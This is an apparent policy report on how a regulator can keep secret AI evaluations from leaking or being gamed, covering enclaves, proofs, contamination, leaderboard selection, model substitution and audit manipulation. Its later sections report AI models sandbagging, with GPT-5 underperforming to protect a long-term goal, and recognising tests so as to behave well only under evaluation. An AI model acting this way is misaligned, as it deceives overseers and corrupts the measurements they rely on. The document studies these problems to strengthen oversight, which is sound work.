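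Homomorphic encryption would let the developer's model process the evaluator's encrypted questions without decrypting them. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci considered it several orders of magnitude too slow for language models. Bicakci chose enclaves over all the cryptographic methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, which seemed prohibitively slow for models with tens of billions of weights. Within seven months, Sable and FlashProve had made the judgement about zero-knowledge proofs out of date, but the 22 seconds per token suggests that Bicakci was right about multi-party computation.

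### Hashmarks

The evaluator may not need any of this machinery if only the answers to a test are dangerous. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing the questions with hashes of the correct answers. Experts write questions that each have one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, and send them to the auditor with the hashed answers. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers. The auditor keeps the questions on which enough hashes agree, without seeing any answers. Any developer can then question its model in private, hash the replies and count the matches.

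The weights never leave the developer, and the public file doesn't contain instructions for making a weapon. But the developer grades its own test, so a regulator would still need proof of the result. The questions are also public, so a developer can train its model on the topics they cover.

Hashmarks also have the weakness of the 20-answer key, because anyone can guess an answer and hash it. A secret random value would stop this, but it would also stop honest developers from checking their answers. Bricman instead hashes each answer together with its question, so that an attacker has to start again for every question, and uses a deliberately slow hash that takes one processor core about a minute. This works well or badly depending on the number of plausible answers:

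- For a yes-or-no question, one guess is enough, since a mismatch means that the other answer is correct.
- If the answer is on a list of 10,000 chemicals, trying them all takes one core a week, or 1,000 rented cores ten minutes. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, that costs about $8.
- If a language model ranks the list and puts the right answer among its first 100 guesses, one core needs at most 100 minutes.

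Bricman acknowledges the danger of ranked guesses, but replies that the aim is only to make the answers too expensive to be worth recovering. A cost of eight dollars won't deter anyone who wants to build a weapon. Hashmarks can protect long, obscure answers that no available model can narrow down, but there will be fewer such answers as models improve.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the three methods for producing a result the other side can trust. The model sizes are the largest in the examples above, except that Google has not published the size of the Gemini model.

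| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties have to trust | The chip's maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | The mathematics and the software that implements it | The same, and in the cheaper versions that both sides follow the protocol |
| Cost | Less than 5% extra time on an H100, according to NVIDIA | Roughly 40 to 90 times the work of running the model | About 22 seconds per token for a small model |
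| Model size | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on one GPU | 400.7 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
| Protects the weights | Yes | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge | Yes |
| Protects the questions | Yes | No | Yes |

An enclave is the only practical choice for a regulator that wants to reuse secret questions on a commercial language model. A proof is better if the regulator can supply new questions each time and wants evidence that will convince people who distrust the chip's maker. Anyone can check a proof years later, although Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind some popular kinds of proof. FlashProve and Sable rely on hashes, which should be harder for such a computer to break. Multi-party computation is worth considering for a small classifier, such as one that sorts job applications.

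A regulator could also have the developer's proving software run inside an enclave. Someone who broke into the chip could then read the questions and perhaps the weights, but still couldn't fake the score.

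## How a secret test set leaks and wears out

The main reason for a regulator to use an enclave is that it can then reuse its secret questions. But a test set can lose its value in several ways, and an enclave prevents only some of them. People and computer systems with access to the questions can expose them, and exposed questions can end up in a model's training data. Even if no question is exposed, developers gradually learn from the scores which models happen to suit the test.

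### Who sees the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns its 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising and would share without solutions. Epoch may test any company's model on the set and publish the result. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI can prevent its rivals from getting similar access.

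Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and first disclosed it around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the test. In a reply in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI staff have denied using it to guide o3's development, and the funding doesn't prove that they did, but Epoch couldn't verify this. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the 50 held-out problems.

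That check can detect cheating only if it raises the score a lot. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving any problem and has memorised none of them. The difference between its scores on the other 250 problems and on the 50 has a standard error of √(0.25/250 + 0.25/50), or 7.7 percentage points, so a gap of up to 15 points could be chance. Withholding the solutions helps only while the problems are too hard for the developer's staff and models to solve. A regulator can avoid this dispute by paying for its own questions, owning them and keeping the answers to itself.

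Question writers are another risk, because a specialist who writes for a regulator may also write training material for a developer. MLCommons bound its suppliers to secrecy and set rules about where the AILuminate questions could come from. According to Trask and colleagues, it did not share the questions widely even within the working groups that had defined the hazards.

### What a promise not to log is worth

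ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, sorts them by how exposed they are. Anyone can download the public puzzles. ARC Prize sends the semi-private ones to developers' APIs to test commercial models. It gives only a few trusted parties access to the private ones, which it uses to decide the prizes in its annual competition. In ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, the semi-private and private sets each have 120 puzzles.

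ARC Prize requires a zero data retention agreement before it tests a company's model, in which the company agrees not to keep the puzzles or the answers. It also turns off web search, because a model that searched for help could send a puzzle to other websites. It acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak over time, so it calls the set semi-private.

An agreement of this kind makes accidents less likely, because the company can't accidentally train on logs it hasn't kept. It also gives the evaluator a legal claim if the company breaks the agreement. But the evaluator can't check that the company has deleted the questions, and to win compensation it might have to prove that a later model learned from them, which is hard.

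The agreement may also have gaps. Anthropic's *API and data retention* limits zero retention to features that don't need to store anything. In June 2026, the company stopped offering it for its most capable models. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps these models' inputs and outputs for 30 days to support its safety work, or longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. The company promises not to train on retained data without the customer's permission. However, a regulator's questions about weapons or hacking look like the misuse the company is trying to catch, so the regulator's most sensitive questions are the most likely to be kept for an investigation.

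According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize rejected these terms and declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. It later reported a score for this class of model, which The Decoder put at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzles. A nonprofit can wait, but a regulator that has to decide before a model's release needs either an exemption for its own account, agreed in advance, or a test in an enclave.

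### What contamination does to a score

To measure the effect of contamination, researchers have to contaminate models deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models, with 34 million to 344 million weights. They put up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the training text. This set contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in total. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies, then asked each model to write out solutions.

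With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing, about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped close to the maximum. But the models had not learned any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero.

A more sensitive measure detected even a single copy. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts each next token. Loss falls as developers spend more computing power on training, and Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this curve to their models:

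L(C, R) = E(R) + C_0(R) × C^(−α(R))

C is the computing power, R is the number of copies, and C_0 and α describe how quickly the loss falls. E(R) is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. The floor was 3.59 for models that had seen no copies and 0.03 for those that had seen 316. Almost every model that had seen at least one copy had a loss below 3.59. If the curve holds far beyond the model sizes tested, no amount of computing power would let a model that had never seen the solutions predict them as well as a small model that had seen them once. But one copy didn't help the small models solve the problems, so a detectable leak doesn't always inflate the score.

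The number of copies needed to inflate a commercial model's score is hard to estimate. For the largest model in the experiment, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. A secret test that leaked once into trillions of tokens would make up a far smaller share, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding more fresh text weakened the copies' effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and a leak into the small datasets developers use for fine-tuning would be much less diluted.

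Long answers are harder to recite from memory. If a model recalls each token correctly with probability q, it recites an answer of T tokens correctly with probability q^T. If q is 99%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens but only 2% for 400. In the most contaminated models, this decline levelled off because the models became more certain as the solution went on. Recall is also disrupted by randomness in how a model picks its tokens, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

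A regulator testing a model's capabilities can therefore limit the benefit of memorisation by asking for long answers, sampled at a normal temperature. This won't help much when testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A refusal takes only a few words, so a model trained on the questions can easily learn to refuse them and still answer similar ones.

Earlier evidence comes from models already in use. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined 31 open models with MATH and another mathematics test, GSM8K. Each has a training part, which developers may use, and a test part, which they should not. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the problems and compared how well each model predicted the original text and the paraphrases. In one version, they gave the model the beginning of a problem and checked whether it continued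 with exactly the right five tokens. If M_o is the accuracy on the originals and M_p the accuracy on the paraphrases, the relative drop is:

δ = (M_o − M_p) / M_o

In one example, a model scores 38.47% on the originals and 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. If the drop is much larger for the training part than for the test part, the model has probably trained on the training part.

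About half of the models showed signs of this. Trask and colleagues cite the result as strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into those models, but it mostly concerns data that developers were allowed to use. Xu and colleagues objected mainly that developers had not disclosed using it, and had less evidence that test questions had leaked. One model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued every passage they tried from 25 of MATH's test problems (0.5% of them). However, their comparison would miss a model trained equally on both parts, because the drop would be the same for each.

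A secret test can also become easier when models train on public examples that resemble it. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of digits. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI uses on screen, although nobody had mentioned colours. The researchers concluded that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material and that this also helped it with hidden puzzles, which are similar to the public ones. They couldn't tell how much it helped or whether Google had intended it.

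Finally, tests wear out because models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the scores of the best models are too close to tell apart. Nearly half of the 60 language tests it examined were saturated, and older tests were more likely to be. Keeping a test private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the matter. The results also depend on how much of the gap between models one attributes to chance. When Akhtar and colleagues used the ordinary formula instead of their own adjustment for chance, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking of the tests changed little. Saturation matters less to a regulator than to someone ranking models, because a test that every good model passes can still identify a bad one.

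### What each score gives away

Even if no question leaks, a secret test can wear out when the regulator tells the developer the model's score after every attempt. The developer keeps the changes that raised the score and drops the rest. Some of those changes helped only because they happened to suit these particular questions. After many rounds, the model does better on the hidden test than on other questions of the same kind. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

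An extreme example shows how much a developer can learn from scores alone. The test has n yes-or-no questions. The developer submits k programs that answer at random but always give the same answer to the same question. Each scores about 50%. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, and then submits a final program that goes with the majority of the k programs on each question. Each vote is now right slightly more than half the time, and the majority is right with a probability of about:

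Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a test of 1,000 questions, 100 random programs produce a final score of about 60%, and 1,000 programs produce about 79%. On new questions, the final program would score 50%, no better than chance.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence that lets an evaluator use a hidden set many times. It needs a second, public set of similar questions. Let a be the model's score on the public set, h its score on the hidden set and T a threshold, such as 5 percentage points. The evaluator reports:

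- a, if |h − a| is no more than T plus a little random noise
- h plus random noise, otherwise

If a model scores 84% on the public questions and 82% on the hidden ones, the developer is told 84%, which it could have worked out for itself. It learns only that the two scores are close. If the hidden score is 70%, the developer learns roughly that, and the evaluator counts one use of the hidden set. After B such uses, the evaluator has to replace it. To keep the error within τ over m attempts, the number of hidden questions has to grow roughly in proportion to:

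√B × log(m) / τ²

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of questions needed, if B stays the same. The method is less promising for language models than this suggests. Developers will train on the public questions, which raises a and opens a gap between a and h, so almost every attempt could count towards B. The reported score can also be wrong by T or more, which is too much if a model is close to the pass mark.

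Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a simpler rule for public rankings in *The Ladder* (2015). The evaluator chooses a step, η, and shows each developer only its best result so far. If s_t is the score on attempt t and r_t is the result shown, then:

- r_t = s_t, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if s_t is higher than r_(t−1) by more than η
- r_t = r_(t−1), otherwise

With a step of 1 point and a previous best of 80%, a score of 80.6% leaves the display at 80%, while 81.3% changes it to 81%. This largely defeats the trick with random programs, because the developer can't tell which programs scored slightly above 50% and which slightly below. Blum and Hardt showed that after k attempts on n questions, the error in the displayed result grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while with ordinary scores it can grow like √(k/n). For 1,000 questions, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises the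 first expression from 0.23 to 0.24 and the second from 0.32 to 1. These numbers describe how the error grows and are far too loose to use as margins of error. The rule suits a competition better than a licence, because a regulator needs to know how this model did, even if it did worse than the last one.

### Picking the best of 27

A developer doesn't need a clever strategy to benefit from repeated tests. It can submit several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose it has N equally good versions, each with a true score of s, and their errors on a test of n questions are independent. The best score will on average be about:

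s + c_N × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The square root is the standard error of one score, and c_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With s at 80% and 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points. For 27 versions, c_N is about 2.0, so the best score is on average about 2.5 points too high. The table also shows the chance that at least one version reaches a pass mark of 82%, even though every version's true accuracy is below that mark.

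| Versions submitted | Average excess of the best score | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 6% |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 27% |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 46% |
| 27 | 2.5 points | 81% |
| 100 | 3.2 points | Over 99% |

Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the excess. If their errors have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 1.3 points for 27 versions.

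The number 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there in March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had tested 10 between January and March. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they didn't release.

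Singh and colleagues couldn't see those private scores, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity to publish only its best result, not that it did so. To measure the possible gain, they also ran a simulation and submitted models to the site. In the simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although their summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions. On the site, two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

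LMArena, which runs the site, rejects much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any developer may test versions privately and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed scores would vary, and that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

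A developer would gain from chance by choosing the luckier of two identical copies, so LMArena's point about the margins of error is correct but doesn't answer the criticism. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site's first public response skipped the point about companies choosing their best score. LMArena's stronger argument is that the bias fades after release because new users keep voting. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. A regulator with a fixed set of secret questions gets no such new data, so if it tests the winning version again on the same questions, it will get much the same inflated score.

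### Keeping a test usable

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts, as NIST does in its face recognition tests. This reduces both adaptive overfitting and lucky passes. However, honest developers may have to wait months to show that they have fixed a fault. The regulator also has to count a company's attempts together with those of its subsidiaries and partners, or the company can avoid the limit by submitting through them.

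Reporting only a pass or a fail reveals much less than an exact score. With a pass mark of 82%, the random programs described above would all fail, and their owner would learn nothing about the answers. But a developer can still submit versions until one passes, so the regulator also needs to limit attempts. Another drawback is that a developer that fails doesn't learn how far it fell short or what to fix.

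A reserve set deals with lucky passes more directly. The regulator tests a model on its regular questions and, if the model passes, tests the same version again on questions it has never used. There was an 81% chance that at least one of the 27 versions in the table would pass the first test. If the developer has to choose one passing version for a second test of 1,000 new questions, its overall chance of success falls to about 5%. However, good models close to the pass mark also fail more often. A model with a true score of 83% would pass a single test 81% of the time but both tests only 66% of the time. ARC Prize uses a similar split in its competition. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and saw their scores on the semi-private puzzles, while the private ones decided the final ranking. Once a regulator sends reserve questions through a developer's API, though, they are no more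 secret than the regular questions.

Writing new questions for every test is the most thorough and most expensive remedy. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for FrontierMath. New questions also make results hard to compare over time, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Even ARC Prize, which writes all its own puzzles, accepts a difference of up to 10 points between public and semi-private scores on the first version of its test, because the public puzzles are easier. A regulator can repeat some old questions to put two tests on the same scale, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

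Marker strings, often called canary strings, help keep leaked files out of training data. The evaluator puts a long random string in every file that contains test questions and asks developers to discard any document with that string before training. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was probably trained on a document containing the string. The method takes almost no effort, but it relies on developers to filter their data and fails when somebody copies a question without the string. The evaluator also has to leave the string out of the prompts it sends, because the developer's systems could use it to detect the test.

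Decoy questions are harder to remove. The regulator can add a few multiple-choice questions with deliberately wrong answers in the key and leave them out of the score. With 10 decoys of four options each, a model that guesses at random has less than one chance in a million of matching the key on all of them, so a model that matches them all has almost certainly learned from a leaked copy. If each copy has different decoys, the regulator can also tell whose copy leaked. Both uses require the answers to leak along with the questions.

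Eventually the regulator has to retire old questions. It could wait for evidence that models do better on them than on new ones of equal difficulty, but that evidence is hard to get. For a model that scores about 80%, a 5-point gap is statistically significant with about 500 old and 500 new questions, but a 1-point gap would take about 12,300 of each. ARC Prize watches the gap between its public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure, but it also releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly every year. A regulator could similarly set an expiry date for each question, and bring that date forward whenever the question passes through a developer's API or the regulator releases another score that depends on it.

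## How a developer or a model can game a test it has not seen

Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from preparing the answers. But the developer may still submit one model for testing and sell another, or make the same model behave better for the regulator than for customers. The developer may also have trained the model so narrowly that it is safe only on the kind of question the regulator announced. The model may also recognise the test without the developer's help, and then behave well only during the test or hide what it can do.

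Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product behaving differently under test. Their software recognised the US emissions test and, according to the official notice that Bucknall and colleagues quote, made the emission controls underperform at all other times. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

Bucknall and colleagues doubt that Volkswagen could have written such precise software without knowing the test procedure in detail, which is an argument for keeping tests secret. But secrecy restrains an AI developer less. Other people operated Volkswagen's cars, so the software had to detect a test on its own. An AI developer usually runs the model on its own servers and knows when an evaluator is using it, whatever the questions are.

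### Testing one model and selling another

Model substitution means presenting one model for the test and supplying a different one to users. The best evidence that sellers do something like this comes from unofficial resellers, who offer cheap access to leading models in countries where the developers don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They checked 24 models sold by three of the services, using a fingerprinting method that compares a model's answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when bought from Google and about 37% from the resellers.

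A failed fingerprint check is strong evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. The study looked at resellers trying to make money, and it doesn't show that any developer has switched models to pass a regulator's test. It does show that expert customers may not notice a switch.

Detecting a substituted model from its text alone is hard. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of compressed, cheaper versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of batches of answers did better on some large models, but it became almost useless when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version. Token probabilities give much stronger evidence, but the provider can decline to supply them. A provider that recognises an auditor's questions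 can also use the genuine model only for those.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore designed a check whose questions don't stand out from ordinary traffic. It compares the service's answers with answers from the evaluator's own copy of the model. A difficulty with such checks is that honest providers run the same model with different settings, which also changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by measuring how surprising each answer is to the genuine model. For an answer of L tokens, the score is:

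z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²), summed over t = 1 to L

Here s_t is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives the token), H_t is the expected surprise at that point, and σ_t² is its variance. Unusual settings shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first adjusts the temperature until the scores balance around zero. It then flags the provider if more answers score above 3 than honest settings would plausibly produce.

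The table shows how often this method detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in simulated audits with answers of ordinary length.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 93% |
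| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services, and 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. In a comparison on short answers, the test by Zhu and colleagues never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests once it had to allow for honest differences in settings. *API-TAIL* detected 33% of such substitutions for Qwen and 89% for Google's Gemma. The last row of the table matters most to a regulator, because a developer already has its own earlier versions, and one of them escaped detection completely.

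All these comparisons with a reference copy also need the genuine weights, which a regulator doesn't have for a proprietary model. The regulator could instead use a commitment, the published fingerprint that fixes which weights the developer submitted. An enclave holding those weights could then score answers the regulator bought as a customer. Serving every customer from an enclave, or proving that randomly chosen answers came from the committed weights, would give stronger evidence but would cost more.

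The regulator has to decide what counts as the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5 before its launch, about 8% of the tasks fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback was a disclosed feature of the product, and evaluators had to choose whether to score the two models together or Fable 5 alone. A regulator in the same position needs commitments to every model in the product, the product's standing instructions and filters, and the rule for choosing between models.

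Commitments wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because the cars on the road ran the same software as the cars in the test, so the software fingerprints would have matched.

### What a developer can hide if it knows what the auditor expects

Computer scientists have studied this problem mostly in audits for discrimination. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. An auditor sends it a batch of applications and calculates the gap in approval rates between two groups:

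μ = P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 0)

The auditor wants to know whether the gap is zero and whether the bank gives customers the same decisions it gives the auditor. The auditor can't see the customers' decisions, so it checks whether the bank's answers look plausible. Let F be the set of systems with no gap and H_a the set of systems the auditor would find plausible.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a bank that knows H_a can always appear both fair and honest. Some system must belong to both F and H_a, because otherwise the auditor would already know that the bank was unfair and wouldn't need an audit. The bank can find such a system and give that system's answers. An auditor that judges plausibility from a public dataset is therefore easy to fool, even if its questions are secret.

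The auditor can make a test harder to game by privately collecting cases whose correct outcome it knows. The bank then has to guess which answers will look plausible, and it does best to change as few of its real answers as possible. If it approves 60% of 500 men and 40% of 500 women, it has to change 100 of the 1,000 answers to close the gap in approval rates. Whether the auditor notices depends on how hard the task is. If good systems get 2% of cases wrong, 100 altered answers will probably stand out. If good systems get 15% wrong, the bank can hide many of its changes among the borderline cases.

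In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Giving the auditor up to 5,000 cases eliminated the hidden gap on the easy task of judging whether a person was smiling, but some of the gap stayed hidden in the other three experiments. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) links the problem to a model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can learn. A company with a high-capacity model can always game a black-box audit with little loss of accuracy, so the paper recommends giving regulators deeper access.

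These studies concern yes-or-no decisions by models far smaller than a chatbot, so their percentages don't apply to chatbots. The theorem's logic still applies, because a chatbot developer that knows which answers a regulator will accept can supply them. But the developer also has to know which questions come from the auditor, and a regulator can try to keep it from finding out.

### Unannounced tests

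A regulator can open ordinary customer accounts after a model's release, ask similar questions there and in the official test, and compare the answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, argue that a second source is essential, because an auditor with only the official channel can't tell a fair company from one that has made its answers fair for the audit. They cite TikTok during the 2024 European elections, when researchers found significant differences between the data from its official API and what the public could see. Such differences can have innocent causes, but they give an auditor reason to investigate.

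The two sources don't have to match perfectly for cross-checks to detect manipulation. In a simulation, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues audited a system that favoured men. The official channel gave each person's sex, while the public one gave only a first name, from which the auditor could guess the sex correctly 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The paper's formula implies a much higher rate, since an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches and the dishonest one about 43. It is therefore still unclear how many checks an auditor needs.

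For a chatbot, the number of questions a regulator needs to ask depends mostly on how rare the bad behaviour is. If a model breaks the rules on 1% of questions in the official test and on 5% from a customer account, the regulator needs about 280 questions through each channel to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.5%, it needs about 2,900 through each.

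The regulator shouldn't use its reserve questions in unannounced tests, and questions about weapons may lead the developer to block the regulator's account. Because the model is already on sale when these tests happen, they can check an earlier audit but can't replace one.

Covert testing can also conflict with formal audit procedure. Zhang and colleagues didn't tell the resellers they were being examined, in case they changed their behaviour. A regulator often can't do this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that current practice requires auditors to notify companies in advance. Notice gives a company time to arrange access, protect its customers' data and prepare to challenge mistakes. A regulator that uses false names may break the provider's terms of service, and a court may be reluctant to accept evidence that the company had no chance to examine.

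A law could resolve the conflict by allowing anonymous test purchases and requiring a formal, announced audit before any penalty. The regulator could also publish a commitment to its questions before it starts, so that the company could later confirm that the regulator hadn't asked many more questions and reported only the worst answers.

### Training for the announced category

Developers can train for a test without seeing its questions if they know its subject. When a regulator announces that it will check whether chatbots help people build weapons, developers will train their chatbots to refuse such requests. The regulator wants this, as long as the chatbots also learn to refuse weapons requests that look different from the ones in the test.

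Suppose a chatbot helps with 5% of dangerous requests. After training on thousands of plainly worded examples, it helps with 0.1% of plainly worded requests but still with 5% of those that emerge gradually over a long conversation. A test containing only plainly worded requests would show a fiftyfold improvement. If one in five real dangerous requests emerges gradually, the true rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the measured rate.

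This can happen without any intention to cheat, and neither a commitment nor an enclave will reveal it, because the tested model is the one on sale. The remedy is to include kinds of question that the developer had no reason to practise, which is easier if the testers know what it did practise. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to clarify which of its alignment tests staff had built after training the model. Such tests are better evidence, but they may still resemble the training material. OpenAI also added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

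Training can also teach a model what tests look like. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against covert misbehaviour reduced it but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

### Hiding an ability

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer might want a low score on a test of hacking or biology because a high one could delay the release or bring extra duties. A model might also sandbag without anyone at the company intending it. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

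Evidence like this comes from artificial scenarios. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts a July 2025 report in which AISI researchers criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Critics of the report replied that its objections didn't apply to all such work, and AISI agreed. The scenarios show that a model can sandbag, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary test.

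AISI has also studied whether evaluators would notice. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest between two of its teams. One produced five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests while the others were decoys. The other team tried ten methods of finding the culprits:

- **Black-box methods**, such as reading transcripts and asking the models to confess, had very little success.
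- **Probes of the models' internal activations** worked fairly well at first, but later gave so many false alarms that the team lost confidence in them.
- **Further training on a related test** exposed some of the sandbagging, but missed models that underperformed only selectively.
- **Further training on the test itself** restored full performance in every case, after a single example of a correct solution.

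Training on the test also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was. This is a bigger problem for a regulator that wants to punish deception than for one that only wants to measure capability. The method also requires permission to train the model and an example of excellent performance, which is hard to write for an open-ended task. AISI cautions that its models may not resemble real sandbaggers, which would probably have to reason about when to underperform and might be easier to detect.

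The contest supports the case for letting evaluators fine-tune a model, preferably in an enclave that hides their examples from the developer.

### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to come from a benchmark. A model's score was how often it judged a randomly chosen test record more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

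These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. But the scores could understate awareness if a model answered dishonestly to hide it. The models' judgments also depended partly on writing style. All of them judged records written by Anthropic's models to be more like real use, regardless of who had supplied the task.

Estimates of how often models suspect a test without being asked depend on the method of measurement. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier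 models and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

Recognition weakens the statistics of a pass even if it is imperfect. Suppose a model breaks the rules at rate v when it doesn't suspect a test, and recognises a share r of the test questions and behaves perfectly on those. The regulator will then observe a rate of only v(1 − r). If the model passes n questions without a violation, the 95% upper bound on v rises from about 3/n to about:

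3 / (n(1 − r))

With 1,000 questions and r at 80%, the bound is 1.5% instead of 0.3%. The regulator could make up for this by asking five times as many questions, but it doesn't know r, so it can't tell how many it needs. As r approaches 100%, that number grows without limit.

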